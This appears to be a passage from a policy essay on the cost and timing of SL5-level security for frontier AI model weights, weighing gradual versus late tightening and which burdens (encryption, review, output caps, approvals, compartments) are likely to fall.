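The five-year estimate in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) was an example, not a forecast. On that estimate, developers who started at once would have finished in 2029. The draft's dates imply that a company could be operating at SL5 between about mid-2028 and mid-2030, so the Task Force is roughly as optimistic as RAND was, although it started later. Thiergart also said that the systems needed to be simplified in one to two years, and that the effort was probably about three years late.

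Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could carry out most of the group's urgent recommendations within about a year. These include cutting the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. Sealed hardware for running models, limits on outgoing data and isolated research networks would take longer. RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before paying for the next, but it advises companies that need several levels within a few years to start the slow measures while they are still working on the lower levels.

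A company also has to stay ready for SL5. Staff have to re-sign their access agreements at least once a year, and repeating the 40-hour check on 1,000 people every 13 months would take about 21 vetting staff, at $3.2 million a year, even if the company never switches SL5 on. Chips bought for an enclave in 2028 would also be due for replacement in 2032, assuming a four-year life.

Because SL5 has a six-month activation period, a company that waits to activate it until it has a model that can automate its research must either leave the model idle for up to six months or use it without full protection. To avoid both, the company would have to decide six months before the model is ready, based on a forecast. A full rehearsal on one of the prototypes that the SL5 Task Force plans to build could show whether it needs to decide even earlier.

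### Tightening gradually or all at once

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for tightening security gradually because he predicts that the US government will eventually demand state-proof security, if only when superintelligence is close. He expects developers that start late to lose more research time, because protecting weights from a state requires new hardware and very different computing clusters, which take several rounds of trial and error to get right. A developer without this hardware and these clusters would have to choose between continuing with its model exposed and waiting while rivals catch up.

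Suppose a company will need full protection in three years. If it tightens security gradually, and this slows its research by 2 per cent in the first year, 5 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, it loses about 2 months in total. If it does nothing until the end, it loses no time before then but has to stop research while it installs everything. The controls are the same afterwards, so tightening gradually saves time only if the halt would last more than about 2 months.

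The weak point in the argument is that the requirements may change. Aschenbrenner writes that security only has to stay ahead of China's spying effort, which he expects to grow rapidly. If it does, some of the early work may be out of date when the company needs it. The last column of the table shows the case in which half of that work is out of date, so the gradual company also has to halt, for half as long as the late one.

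| Length of the late halt | Late company loses | Gradual company loses, fixed requirements | Gradual company loses, half the work out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 2.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 2.0 months | 8.0 months |

If requirements stay fixed, gradual tightening is better than a late halt that would last more than about two months. If half the early work goes out of date, that threshold rises to about four months. In the 2024 workshop poll, a majority doubted that even a well-funded government could bring a developer to SL5 within six months, and Karnofsky thought that doing it within two years would take a pause or something close to one. Both views suggest that a halt for SL5 would last longer than four months, so gradual tightening would be better even if half the early work were wasted.

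The late crackdown might also never come. If its probability is one in three and it would set a company back six months, a company that waits loses two months on average, the same as one that tightens gradually under fixed requirements. Better AI tools could shorten a late programme, because they will do more of the software work in three years than they can now. They would do little to speed up construction, background checks or chip design. A developer can therefore reasonably start those parts early and leave some of the software until later, provided it does not need that software's protection in the meantime.

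The requirements will probably rise for at least the next few years, because later versions of the draft will add controls from defence standards and probably measures against misbehaving AI models. Any savings from experience could help pay for these additions, in which case SL5 would get stronger without getting cheaper.

### Costs that fall and costs that stay

The burden of a security measure is likely to shrink if the work it requires can be done faster without weakening the protection. It will mostly remain if the model's protection comes from delay, the involvement of a second person or limits on who has information.

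| Cost | Likely course | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Falls | Chips and better software take over the work |
| Code review and rewriting | Falls per change | AI does more of it, but the number of changes may grow |
| Standards work | Falls | Companies reuse one standard, and computers collect the evidence |
| Cap on outgoing data | Stays | A thief has to wait because everyone does |
| Second approvals | Stays | The protection comes from a second, independent person |
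| Compartments | Stays | People cannot reveal what they do not know |

The cap on outgoing data could become looser as models grow. If the weights fill 8 terabytes instead of 2, a company can let out four times as much data per second and stealing them will take just as long. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially. But if the company's agents produce ten times as much text while the weights grow fourfold, the cap will restrict them more than before. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and call for other controls where it is not.

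Software can make second approvals quicker, for example by summarising a request so that the approver reads one page instead of ten. But an approver who reads only the summary depends on the program that wrote it, and an attacker who controls that program can hide the dangerous part of the request. To reduce the risk of collusion, the draft repeats official advice to rotate the pairs of approvers, which makes scheduling harder and saves no time.

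Compartmentalisation is probably the burden least likely to shrink. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting secrets, and their top security levels restrict remote work, travel and communication. The SL5 draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. Companies could recover some of the lost exchange between teams with a system that lets researchers check whether another team has already tried an experiment. But that system would have to hold every team's secrets, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

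Suppose security measures slow a company's research by 10 per cent, with 4 points from waiting for code review and 6 from caps on outgoing data, second approvals and compartments. If AI tools cut the review delay to 1 point and nothing else changes, the slowdown falls to 7 per cent. Over two years, the company loses about 1.7 months instead of 2.4. If it has a six-month lead, hardening then has to cut the risk of theft by 28 percentage points instead of 40 to make up for the delay. Removing the last point of review delay would lower that only to 24, so any further large reduction would have to come from letting more data out, requiring fewer approvals or opening some of the compartments.
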